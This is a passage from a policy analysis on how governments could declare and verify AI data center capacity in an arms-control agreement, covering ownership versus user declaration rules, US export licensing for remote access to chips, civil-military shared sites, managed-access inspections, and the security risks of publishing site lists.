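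Suppose a campus in Johor has 400 MW of IT power. An American cloud company owns chips that use 250 MW, and a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary owns chips that use the other 150 MW. The American company rents 100 MW of its share to a Chinese AI developer and uses the rest itself. The table shows what each country would declare if the subsidiary counts as Chinese.

| Who declares | United States | China | Malaysia |
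|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | 0 | 0 | 400 MW |
| Chip owner's state | 250 MW | 150 MW | 0 |
| User's state | 150 MW | 250 MW | 0 |

The United States appears to have 100 MW more computing capacity than China if the chip owner's state declares the capacity, and 100 MW less if the user's state does. Each government would have a reason to argue for the rule that suited it.

Outsiders could compare only the host state's figure with the campus's cooling equipment, since the tenants may share chillers. Malaysia could also use its own laws to collect the information. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations. But if only the United States and China had signed the agreement, nobody would declare the campus.

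A rule based on chip ownership would cover the campus without Malaysia's help. BIS's 2025 scheme for approving foreign data centers, since abandoned, similarly required the chips' owner to apply. But if China treated the subsidiary as a Malaysian company, the subsidiary's 150 MW would be missing from China's list. Negotiators could prevent this by assigning chips to the country of the owner's ultimate parent.

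A rule that requires the user's state to declare the chips comes closest to covering what a rival wants to know, but that state may have the least information because it may not know what its companies rent abroad. Idle chips would also go undeclared, since they have no user.

The worst outcome would be for the two governments to use different rules. If the United States declared by owner and China by user, each would declare 250 MW. The total would be 500 MW, because both would include the 100 MW that the Chinese developer rents. If the United States declared by user and China by owner, each would declare 150 MW and the rented 100 MW would be on neither list.

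Richardson and colleagues give some idea of how much a rule based on companies could cover. They compiled data on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value, which the researchers use as a rough proxy for computing capacity. Chinese companies' projects made up 5% of the value, although this figure is probably too low because public information on China is scarce.

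The United States could therefore report on a large share of foreign capacity through its own companies. But the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, or 36% of the value. Their data also end in the third quarter of 2024 and so exclude much of the recent construction.

Ideally, the host state would probably declare each site once, with its total power. The owners' and users' states would then report their shares under the same site number, and nobody would add those shares to the total. In the Johor example, the owners' shares should add up to 400 MW. If they came to only 300 MW, the governments would know that 100 MW of chips had no declared owner. An agreement between only the United States and China would lack the host's figure, and the most practical basis for it would be ownership by ultimate parent company.

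### The American licensing rule

For years, American export controls covered chip shipments but not rented computing time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing over a network was not subject to its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import an advanced Nvidia chip could generally rent one in Malaysia instead.

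A US rule in force since November 19, 2026, is meant to close this gap by stopping companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS 2026). A company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

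The threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At its 8-bit speed, an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Just over four of Nvidia's GB200 racks would reach it, using about 0.6 MW. A satellite image could not show whether a site the size of Nusajaya had set aside that many racks for a Chinese customer, so officials will have to rely on records.

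The rule also covers some ways around the threshold. Companies must add up the computing that a customer group receives across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work over a network. A data center that opens without Chinese customers needs a license if it later provides them with more than the threshold. Sites that passed the threshold before the rule took effect have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one.

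Exporters also need licenses to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the US government considers likely routes for diverting chips to China. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), shipments to American-owned companies there are exempt if monthly reports are filed. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt from the data center rule. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licensing requirements.

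Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, so it has a lot to lose. Two days after the rule's text was published, the Malaysian government announced that data centers there must comply (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

### What companies must know about their customers

The licensing rule depends on what a company knows. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge if a company deliberately avoided finding out. A chip supplier therefore cannot safely ignore signs that a data center serves Chinese customers. The data center's operator has to know each large customer's ultimate parent and how much computing the operator provides to that group of customers across all linked sites.

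A separate US rule from January 2026, on selling chips to China itself, explicitly requires the company receiving the chips to use rigorous "know your customer" procedures to keep out unauthorized remote users (Federal Register, 2026). Exporters must also give BIS lists of intended cloud users in China, Russia and several other countries, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

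These records could fill in the owner and user fields of a site declaration, at least for American chips. They would contain little about a data center full of Huawei chips, or about customers below the threshold. Only the US government would receive them. It could use them to check China's account of what Chinese companies rent abroad, but China would have no equivalent records on American companies unless it created a similar system.

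The licensing rule also gives Chinese companies a reason not to disclose their rentals. If China declared that one of its companies was renting 100 MW in Johor, American officials could use the declaration to look for an unlicensed supplier. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also contains contestable claims about the legality of some earlier rentals, so even an old contract might be risky to disclose. China would probably want the United States to promise not to use declarations to enforce export controls, and Washington would be reluctant to do so.

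### Users who change in hours

The largest sites take one to two years to build, but a cloud company can stop one customer's work and start another's on the same chips within hours. The halls and chillers would look the same. Colocation tenants change more slowly because they must move their own chips in and out.

A list of users on a given date could miss a short rental. If governments exchanged lists dated January 1 and July 1, a customer that rented 10,000 H100-equivalents for 28 hours in March would be on neither list. That rental would provide enough computing to reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

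It would be better to report each customer's total use over the six months. The March rental comes to 280,000 H100-hours, where an H100-hour is one H100 chip running for one hour. A customer with 1,000 H100-equivalents would reach that total in under 12 days. A government could report any customer that used more than 280,000 H100-hours, regardless of how many chips it rented at once.

Cloud companies already measure usage to bill for it. Identity checks would link each bill to a real company and its parent, making it harder for a customer to stay below a limit by opening several accounts. The US Commerce Department proposed such checks in 2024 for foreign customers training AI models on American clouds, but Shah and Feldman consider the proposal effectively dead.

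The United States and China might be able to collect these records from their own companies abroad. Richardson and colleagues note that both countries have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Those laws would cover American and Chinese cloud companies operating in Malaysia, but not one from a third country.

Identity checks are weakest when customers rent through an intermediary. If a Singapore company rents chips from a cloud company and resells the computing time, the cloud company may know only the reseller. The cloud company would have to require the reseller to identify its customers, and trust the answers.

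### Rivals under one roof

American and Chinese companies may rent space a few meters apart in the same colocation building. Shah and Feldman warn that a tenant or technician with regular access could plant a spying device near a rival's servers, or replace a part with one altered to send out data. Technicians replace servers constantly, and many are short-term contractors, so another person carrying a spare part would not look unusual. The most valuable target would be a model's weights, the trained parameters that would let a thief run it.

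Tenants can also attack each other digitally. Flaws in graphics chips, in the software that divides machines among customers, and in cooling and management systems have sometimes let one tenant look into another's systems or disrupt its work. A company can fix known flaws quickly, but sharing equipment gives an attacker more chances to exploit them first.

Shah and Feldman do not cite a known theft of this kind. A developer that rents a whole hall can control who comes near its servers, so it faces less danger than one with a few racks on a shared floor. But space is scarce in Southeast Asia, so tenants often take whatever is available, and landlords rarely reveal who else is in the building. Shah and Feldman want companies with advanced AI systems to find out who their neighbors are, and suggest that regulators set standards for building access, staff screening and new hardware, though the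 United States has less power to impose such standards abroad than at home.

Shared buildings would also make inspections harder. An American inspector counting a Chinese tenant's chips might have to walk past another company's servers, and either tenant could object that the visit was a cover for spying. Landlords could reduce this problem by giving rivals separate halls with their own entrances and electricity meters. The licensing rule may encourage this, since Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. Separate meters would also let inspectors measure each tenant's power use directly, which they could not do from chillers that serve the whole building.

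## Data centers that serve civilian and government users together

Intelligence agencies and armed forces rent computing capacity from the same companies as civilian customers, sometimes in the same buildings. Even a rival state that knew every tenant in a data center might not know how much of the computing was for a government.

### Why military work looks like any other

Suppose a hall's computers can draw 100 MW. During the day, chips using 60 MW run a consumer chatbot, 25 MW train the owner's next model, 10 MW search satellite images for an intelligence agency, and 5 MW plan an army's supply routes. At night fewer people use the chatbot, so the operator reassigns 30 MW of its chips to the intelligence agency. The agency now has four times as much computing capacity, but the hall uses the same electricity and gives off the same heat, and nobody has had to deliver chips or move cables.

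All four users can share the hall because AI mostly needs one kind of calculation, multiplying large tables of numbers. The purpose depends on the data and the instructions, which are in the computers' memory and usually travel through the fiber in encrypted form. A detailed power meter might distinguish training from answering questions, because the chips in a training run tend to work and pause together, but its readings would not show whether the model was for a hospital or an air force. Even the operator may not know the purpose if it rents out the chips and customers run their own software.

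### Government regions and ordinary clouds

American agencies have bought computing from commercial cloud companies for more than a decade. The CIA signed a $600 million contract with Amazon in 2013. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle contracts worth up to $9 billion in total, for work ranging from unclassified to top secret.

The most sensitive work generally runs in government regions, groups of data centers reserved for government customers. Amazon has separate regions for top secret, secret, and sensitive but unclassified work. These regions are physically and logically separate from its commercial cloud, according to heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*. In 2025, Amazon announced it would spend up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 GW of AI and supercomputing capacity to them. At the New Carlisle site's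 ratio of computing to power, the added capacity would support roughly 860,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents, depending on whether the 1.3 GW is facility power or IT power.

Government customers use much the same equipment as commercial cloud customers. They can use Trainium and Nvidia chips and models such as Anthropic's Claude, according to ITPro's *AWS pledges $50 billion to expand AI and HPC infrastructure*. A government data center might therefore look the same as a commercial one in a photograph.

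Less sensitive government work often runs in the ordinary commercial cloud. US agencies began moving systems from their own servers to the cloud in 2011, under common security standards, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026). An agency's data may therefore be in the same building as a retailer's.

### Private data centers on military bases

The US Army is combining commercial and military computing by leasing land on its bases to private developers. In March 2026 it conditionally chose the investment firm Carlyle for 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne for 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. The developers would pay all the costs, about $2 billion for each project, and the Army would receive computing capacity in exchange for the land, according to Wallstreetcn's *以土地换算力* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.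 Epoch AI estimates that land, buildings and utility works cost $12 billion per gigawatt, so $2 billion would pay for about 170 MW of IT power, not including chips. The Army eventually wants campuses that combine commercial computing, sensitive military data processing and power plants.

In November 2026 the Army offered 25-year leases on nine other bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood (Cook 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). The Army's notice describes the data centers as commercial and rules out any proposal without a power plant (quoted in Wilkins 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). Developers must also be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails (Udinmwen 2026, *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*). Analysts estimating a data center's power from the size of its power plant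 would therefore have to subtract the base's needs.

Analysts may also have fewer local records to check for data centers on or near military bases. Local leaders may be unable to stop these projects, according to WHRO's *Military data centers are sparking opposition, but local leaders may be powerless* (2026). If a developer doesn't need local approval, it may not have to file the plans and permit applications that reveal much about other American sites.

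A data hall's location is a poor guide to how it is used. A hall inside an Army base may mostly serve companies, and one in a suburban business park may run intelligence work.

### Shared sites in other countries

Some of the evidence that civilian and government users share data centers comes from wars. In 2024, hackers linked to Ukraine's security service claimed to have virtually destroyed a data center used by Russia's military and by energy and telecom companies, according to the American Security Project. In March 2026, Iran attacked three Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and its state media said the aim was to find out whether they hosted American military and intelligence work. The attacks show that Iran suspected the sites were shared, but they don't confirm it.

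Under its policy of military-civil fusion, China seeks to integrate the wider economy with defense, according to Project Ploughshares' *The dilemma of dual-use AI*. The state-owned companies China Telecom and China Mobile both have data centers at Horinger and sell cloud services to government offices as well as companies. In January 2025, both were on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", along with Huawei and Tencent. The list reflects the Pentagon's view of a company's ties, so it is not evidence that any particular building runs military work.

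### Vaynman and Volpe's two conditions

Most weapons technologies also have civilian uses, but some are much harder to limit than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compare 24 of these technologies and explain the difference by two conditions. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

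If military and civilian uses look alike, a state has to examine its rival more closely to detect cheating. If the technology is also highly integrated, that examination will also reveal secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. States can often cope with one of these problems. Civilian nuclear plants can help to make weapons, but they are isolated enough from the rest of the economy that many countries accept inspectors. Shipyards hold many secrets, but the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not need inspectors because warships had visible guns and armor. When a technology has both problems, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone, states need inspections that they are unwilling to accept.

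Missile silos have neither problem, although long-range missiles were once hard to tell apart from space rockets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, with inspectors at both missile and space launch sites because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for both. The Soviets refused. By the late 1960s they were putting missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets were growing larger and still flew from well-known launch centers. American intelligence could easily tell the two apart by 1971, and the United States stopped demanding inspections in the missile talks of the 1970s.

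Biotechnology has both problems. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it. Later negotiations to add inspections failed.

Data centers are not among the 24 technologies because they are not weapons. But in a short table of other examples, Vaynman and Volpe rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They warn against treating such examples as support for their theory, since states have had little reason to limit these technologies. Applying their criteria directly to data centers is a better test.

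| Criterion | Missile silos | Biotechnology | AI data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical differences | Silos look unlike space launch pads | The same microbe can serve medicine or a weapon | Often none between civilian and military halls |
| Development | Missiles and space rockets diverged | Research and equipment overlap | Many of the same chips and models |
| Deployment | Separate military sites | Weapons work can hide in medical institutes | Some separate government regions, some shared clouds |
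| Speed of conversion | Slow | Often fast | Hours or less |
| Military integration | Low | Low | High and rising |
| Civilian integration | Low | High | High |

By these criteria, data centers fall in the dead zone if a rule limits military computing but not civilian computing. They may be even harder to inspect than biotechnology because they are integrated into the military, whereas biological weapons programs are isolated from most other military work. Vaynman and Volpe expect limits on military AI to fail for similar reasons. They suggest rules on state behavior instead, although a state could then respond to a violation only after the harm was done.

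A rule that treats all computing alike avoids half of the problem, because outsiders would not need to know whether a data center's users were military or civilian. They would only need to recognize a large AI data center, which they can usually tell from a warehouse. Inspections would still put secrets at risk, so data centers under such a rule would be more like warships, except that their chips are indoors, unlike the guns on a warship's deck. Daley similarly places the computing used for advanced AI between missile silos and biotechnology. This computing needs visible buildings, power and cooling, but one cluster of chips may serve company research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs.

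The chemical industry offers some hope because it accepted inspections even though, like AI, it has widespread civilian uses that are hard to tell from weapons work. Vaynman and Volpe explain that chemical companies were already heavily regulated by the 1990s and had relatively few valuable secrets left to lose. Biotechnology companies, which were protecting new discoveries, opposed inspections. AI companies are more like the biotechnology companies, because details of how they train a model can be very valuable to a competitor.

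### How chemical inspectors work around secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* has detailed rules for managed access, which lets a host shield secrets during a challenge inspection. The requesting state must name the site and describe the suspected violation. Inspectors may collect only facts relevant to that suspicion and must start with the least intrusive methods. No one on the team can be a citizen of the requesting or inspected state.

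The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off displays. It can limit sample tests to whether chemicals relevant to the convention are present, so inspectors don't learn the rest of a company's recipe. At a site with many sensitive buildings, it can ask inspectors to choose a certain number to enter, and it can do the same with the rooms inside.

In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. If it refuses full access, it must try to resolve the suspicion another way. It may protect national security secrets, but it may not use this right to conceal a violation.

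These rules are largely untested, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

### A hall with classified tenants

Suppose a declared hall has 1,000 racks that use 100 kilowatts each, and an intelligence agency rents 200 of them. A rival government suspects that the hall has newer chips than the host declared. The two governments agree that inspectors will check only the number and type of chips.

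Before the inspectors arrive, the host covers the labels, screens and network connections on the agency's racks. The inspectors count all the racks and read the meter on the hall's power cables. They then choose racks at random for the host to open. The host opens the chosen commercial racks fully, but uncovers only enough of the agency's racks to identify the chips.

The rack count and the meter reading would probably work well, because neither reveals what anyone is computing. But if the host covered only the agency's racks, inspectors could count the covers and learn how much capacity the agency rented. The host could avoid this by covering all 1,000 racks the same way.

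Random selection would fail if the host put the agency's racks off limits. If 50 racks contained undeclared chips and all 50 were among the agency's 200, inspectors could open every other rack in the hall and find nothing. The power meter would not reveal them either, since newer chips can use the same power as older ones. To be believed, the host would therefore have to let inspectors identify the chips in any rack they chose.

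Managed access would work much less well for checking what the chips had been doing. The host of an inspection at a chemical plant can usually cover the computers and still leave inspectors plenty to examine, but in a data center the computers are the main evidence. Chemicals may also leave traces in the soil or on a wall that a test can detect without revealing much else. A finished calculation leaves no comparable trace, only records that the host could alter.

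Switching off the computers to protect secrets would also be expensive. A 100 MW hall would lose about $3 million a day, based on the energy data firm Cleanview's estimate of what AI data centers earn. Most of the customers affected would have nothing to do with the dispute.

### Checks that reveal less

Technical checks might eventually show how a data center is used without exposing the work itself. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing. Belfield suggests this for a government checking domestic companies. It would be harder between rival states, because an intelligence agency would have to let a foreign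 auditor's messages reach its classified computers.

The full accounting of large-scale computing that Baker and colleagues propose would have to include classified tenants. If agencies renting a fifth of Stargate Abilene were exempt, about 204,000 H100-equivalents would go uncounted. That is enough to reach the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in under an hour and a half. A government could also let a private AI company use the exempt chips for a forbidden training run.

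Daley warns that even if reports omit the content of the work, monitors could learn from them which sites support national security, how quickly a country can mobilize its computing capacity, and where its bottlenecks are. A series of reports might also reveal when and how often a laboratory runs experiments. Daley therefore wants monitoring systems to have "filterability", meaning that they separate the answer to the agreed question from everything else and let the inspected state check what they collected, kept and disclosed. Nobody has shown that such a system would work against a determined government.

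### What to leave out of a declaration

Because use is so hard to check, governments could declare each building without saying what happens inside. A declaration of the Fort Bliss site could give its location, power and opening date but omit the Army's share of its computing capacity. This would reassure a rival that the site was not a secret and give it a rough idea of how much military computing the site could support. It would not show how much military work was happening there, so a cautious rival might assume that the Army could use all of the capacity.

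A separate list of government-only sites would give a rival more information, but it could also mislead. Suppose a country lists 1.3 GW of government data centers and 10 GW of commercial ones. If its armed forces then rent a tenth of the commercial capacity, the computing available to the government rises by 77%, but neither list changes. Governments could promise to keep military work in the listed government buildings, much as arms control treaties kept missiles at declared bases. This promise would be harder to check by satellite, because images can show a missile outside its declared base but not whether a commercial data center is doing military work.

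The two countries would also argue about what counts as a government site. If the test were ownership, China Telecom's data centers would count as government sites even when they served shops and schools, while Amazon's top secret region would count as commercial. A test based on use would be fairer, but it would depend on information that outsiders can hardly check.

Checking only total capacity avoids that argument. The total sets an upper limit on everything a country could do with its declared chips, including military work, and outsiders can partly check it by measuring cooling equipment. This approach suits an agreement that limits how much computing each country may have. But a large total could mean a large army of AI systems or just a popular chatbot, and a rival couldn't tell from it whether a forbidden training run was under way. A cap would also restrict ordinary businesses along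 with the military.

For a first agreement, it would probably be most practical for states to declare every large building and its total capacity, with the "main user" field optional. The total would have to include classified tenants' chips. Otherwise a government could leave out any amount of a site's capacity on grounds of secrecy, and its rivals could not check how much it had left out.

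## What a site list gives away

A site list that reassures a rival can also help it plan an attack. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem has prevented many arms control agreements.

### Coe and Vaynman's argument

Weapons are expensive, so two rivals could both save money by agreeing on limits and settling their disputes on the terms an arms race would have produced anyway. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why they rarely do, because a government could remove that fear by giving inspectors enough access. Coe and Vaynman's explanation has three premises:

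- A government will keep to a limit only if it is likely enough to be caught cheating.
- Giving a rival more access raises the chance that it will catch any cheating.
- The same access may help the rival in a war or an arms race, and the rival cannot credibly promise not to use what it learns.

An agreement needs enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the rival would do better by exploiting what it has seen. If deterring cheating takes that much access, no agreement will work.

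Suppose a government would gain 70 points of advantage if it understated a data center's power without being caught, and lose 30 if a rival caught it. On average, understating would leave the government better off unless the chance of detection was at least 70%. Under the 5% rule for comparing declarations with outside estimates, a rival would question a site with twice its declared power 84% of the time, but one with 1.5 times its declared power only 46% of the time. If being questioned counted as being caught, outside observation would deter the larger lie but not the smaller one.

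Coe and Vaynman call an agreement that relies only on outside observation a "closed deal". Deterring the smaller lie would take an "open deal", in which the government cooperates with the checks. They count voluntary reports as cooperation, because a rival may infer more from a report than the government meant to reveal. A site list is therefore a form of openness, though a much milder one than allowing an inspector into the computer hall.

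In their model, if access revealed nothing useful in a war, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, neither would be worse off militarily than without a deal, and both would save the cost of the arms race. Negotiators should therefore work as hard on keeping irrelevant details out of a declaration as on catching false entries.

Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. Inspectors looking for banned weapons needed to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden his weapons programs. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, which American officials took as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman cite research that found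 no evidence for the common view that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran.

The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles shows how narrower inspections can reveal less. The United States first proposed inspections of missile facilities anywhere and at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them at its own sites. It later proposed access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman chose their cases, and other disputes also affected these negotiations, so the history shows that security fears can block an agreement but not how often they do.

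By these criteria, data centers are a mixed case. The buildings are large and slow to construct, which favors an agreement. But inspections would be risky, because the chips look the same whether their users are civilian or military, and they share the building with trained models and sometimes government tenants. The risks are smaller where civilian companies own the sites and a free press already reports on them, as in the United States.

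### What a list adds to public coordinates

Many of the largest American sites are already in Epoch AI's public database, so an enemy does not need a site list to find them. Rounding the coordinates on the list would not hide a 1,000 MW campus from a satellite.

A list would still let a military planner confirm that a suspected building held AI chips, rank sites by computing capacity, and locate any sites they had missed. Other details are harder to see from outside, and most are unnecessary for a basic check.

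| Detail | Can outsiders already see it? | What an enemy could learn | Is it needed for a basic check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Usually, for large sites | Where the site is | Yes |
| Total power | Roughly | Which sites matter most | Yes |
| Power feeds | Lines and substations, but not always how much the site depends on each | How easily the site could lose power | No |
| Spare capacity | Poorly | How well the site could withstand damage | No |
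| Tenants | Seldom | Whose work an attack would stop | No |
| Expansion plans | Partly, from permits and cleared land | When the site will become more important | Only for early warning |

A dispute could lead a government to reveal some of these details anyway. If it explained a suspicious estimate by saying that three of every eight chillers were spares, it would also tell its rival how much cooling the site could lose and keep running. Governments would be safer giving such answers only about the disputed site, and only to the officials handling the question.

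### How easily a site could be damaged

The best-known public assessment of AI data centers' physical security is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), by the American company Gladstone AI. In November 2024, Gladstone staff visited a data center with former special forces members, one of whom estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's security lead thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year, partly because many critical parts have waiting lists of several years.

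Harris and Harris conclude that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion site out of action for more than six months. These are experts' estimates after a visit to one site, and nobody tested the attack. An operator also said that simple, cheap additions could block the cheapest version of the attack. Harris and Harris were arguing for much tighter security, so they had reason to emphasize weaknesses, but the long wait for parts makes their estimate of more than six months plausible.

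The published version leaves out the component and the method of attack. A declaration could usefully do the same, since the existence of a $2 billion building is hard to hide but its weakest part need not be made public.

### The attacks in the Gulf

Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in March 2026 showed that the danger is real. After American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, Iran fired drones and missiles at the Gulf states, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). On March 1, drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another exploded near one in Bahrain, damaging it.

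Amazon divides its cloud in the UAE into three zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that the strikes knocked out two of the zones. The Uptime Institute called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies. Amazon confirmed disruption to about 60 of its services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. The disruption affected banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery.

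As Kahn (2026) notes in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, the cloud runs on buildings with addresses. Iran found Amazon's sites without a declaration from their hosts, so keeping them off a list would not have protected them. But the loss of two zones at once suggests that hosts would be unwise to declare which sites back each other up.

### When a shared building is a lawful target

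Data centers have no special status in the law of armed conflict. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, a building is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A privately owned building can meet this test because of how its tenants use it. The United States and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but lawyers generally regard its basic targeting rules as binding on all states.

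An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and property damage would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as choosing a weapon or time of day that would harm fewer civilians.

In the managed access example, an intelligence agency rented 200 of a hall's 1,000 racks. If the agency used them to plan military operations, the whole building could be a lawful target, even though the other 800 racks serve civilians. The attacker would have to weigh the likely harm to staff and neighbors. Lawyers disagree about how far it must also weigh the loss of banking or hospital services that run on those 800 racks.

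The newsletter article *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, but did not disclose whether the attacks affected its work. Outsiders cannot tell whether the damaged buildings were lawful targets without knowing what was running in them.

A declaration that named an army as a tenant would strengthen an attacker's legal case for striking the site, which is another reason to make the "main user" field optional. But a government should not falsely describe a shared site as purely civilian, because if the lie were exposed, rivals could doubt its descriptions of sites that really are civilian.

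### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think it is useful for data centers to be vulnerable. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could discourage a country from racing to build superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a country that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that overwhelmed its rivals, even their nuclear forces. The rivals could not rely on its promises, so they would try to stop it first. They could, because leading AI projects need data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. If everyone expected sabotage, a bid for dominance would look less attractive. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss which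 activities would provoke a response, to start with milder forms of sabotage, and to avoid protecting their sites in ways that look like preparation for such a bid. Harris and Harris, by contrast, want American sites to be much harder to attack.

A site list would help make the threat of sabotage credible, but critics doubt that the threat would work. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a country that stops its program loses it just as surely as one whose program is sabotaged, so a threatened country might take the risk and continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined country would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down, and that its response to milder sabotage would reveal its intentions.

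Critics also worry that rivals would not have time to respond. David Abecassis argues that once AI systems do AI research without human help, they could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections this would take months to years.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centers are poor measures of progress, which is the objection that matters most for site lists. China might collect chips for an ordinary cloud service, and the United States might mistake this for a race and attack. China might also find a better algorithm and get ahead without any unusual construction. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors.

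A site list has a serious weakness. A saboteur can learn from it where the chips are, but almost nothing about whether the work there justifies an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if countries protected their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, with a risk of nuclear war. Better distributed training could eventually weaken even that threat, because developers would no longer need large data centers.

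### Making a list less dangerous

Karl Mueller's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a government can avert attacks on AI projects: make attacks likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or give rivals reasons not to attack. Hiding sites helps make attacks fail, while openness can reassure rivals, so a government that declares its sites gives up some of the protection of secrecy to give rivals more reason not to attack. It can recover part of that protection through resilience, such as keeping spare equipment and spreading important work over several sites. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller favor greater resilience over limits on the pace of AI progress.

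Governments could also exchange lists confidentially, as the United States and Russia did with their missile sites. This would keep the lists from terrorists and hostile third countries unless someone leaked or stole them, but the rival that received the list might be the most likely attacker. Coe and Vaynman suggest giving a third party the sensitive information and having it report only whether each side is complying. Both governments would have to trust the third party to be fair and to keep spies out, which the inspectors in Iraq failed to do.

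Coarser figures would reveal less but make cheating easier. Under the 5% rule, a rival would question a site declared at exactly 500 MW if its own estimate exceeded 770 MW. If the government declared only a range of 500 to 1,000 MW, an honest site could have as much as 1,000 MW, so the rival would not question it until its estimate exceeded 1,540 MW.

Delaying publication would also make the list less useful, because the largest sites grow so fast that a list published a year late would give little warning. Governments could give each other current figures and publish older ones.

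States could also promise not to attack the sites on the list. India and Pakistan have had such an agreement for their nuclear facilities since January 27, 1991. Every January 1, each country gives the other the latitude and longitude of its reactors, enrichment plants and other nuclear sites. Each has promised not to damage the other's sites or help anyone else do so. Diplomats hand over the lists simultaneously in Islamabad and New Delhi, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026).

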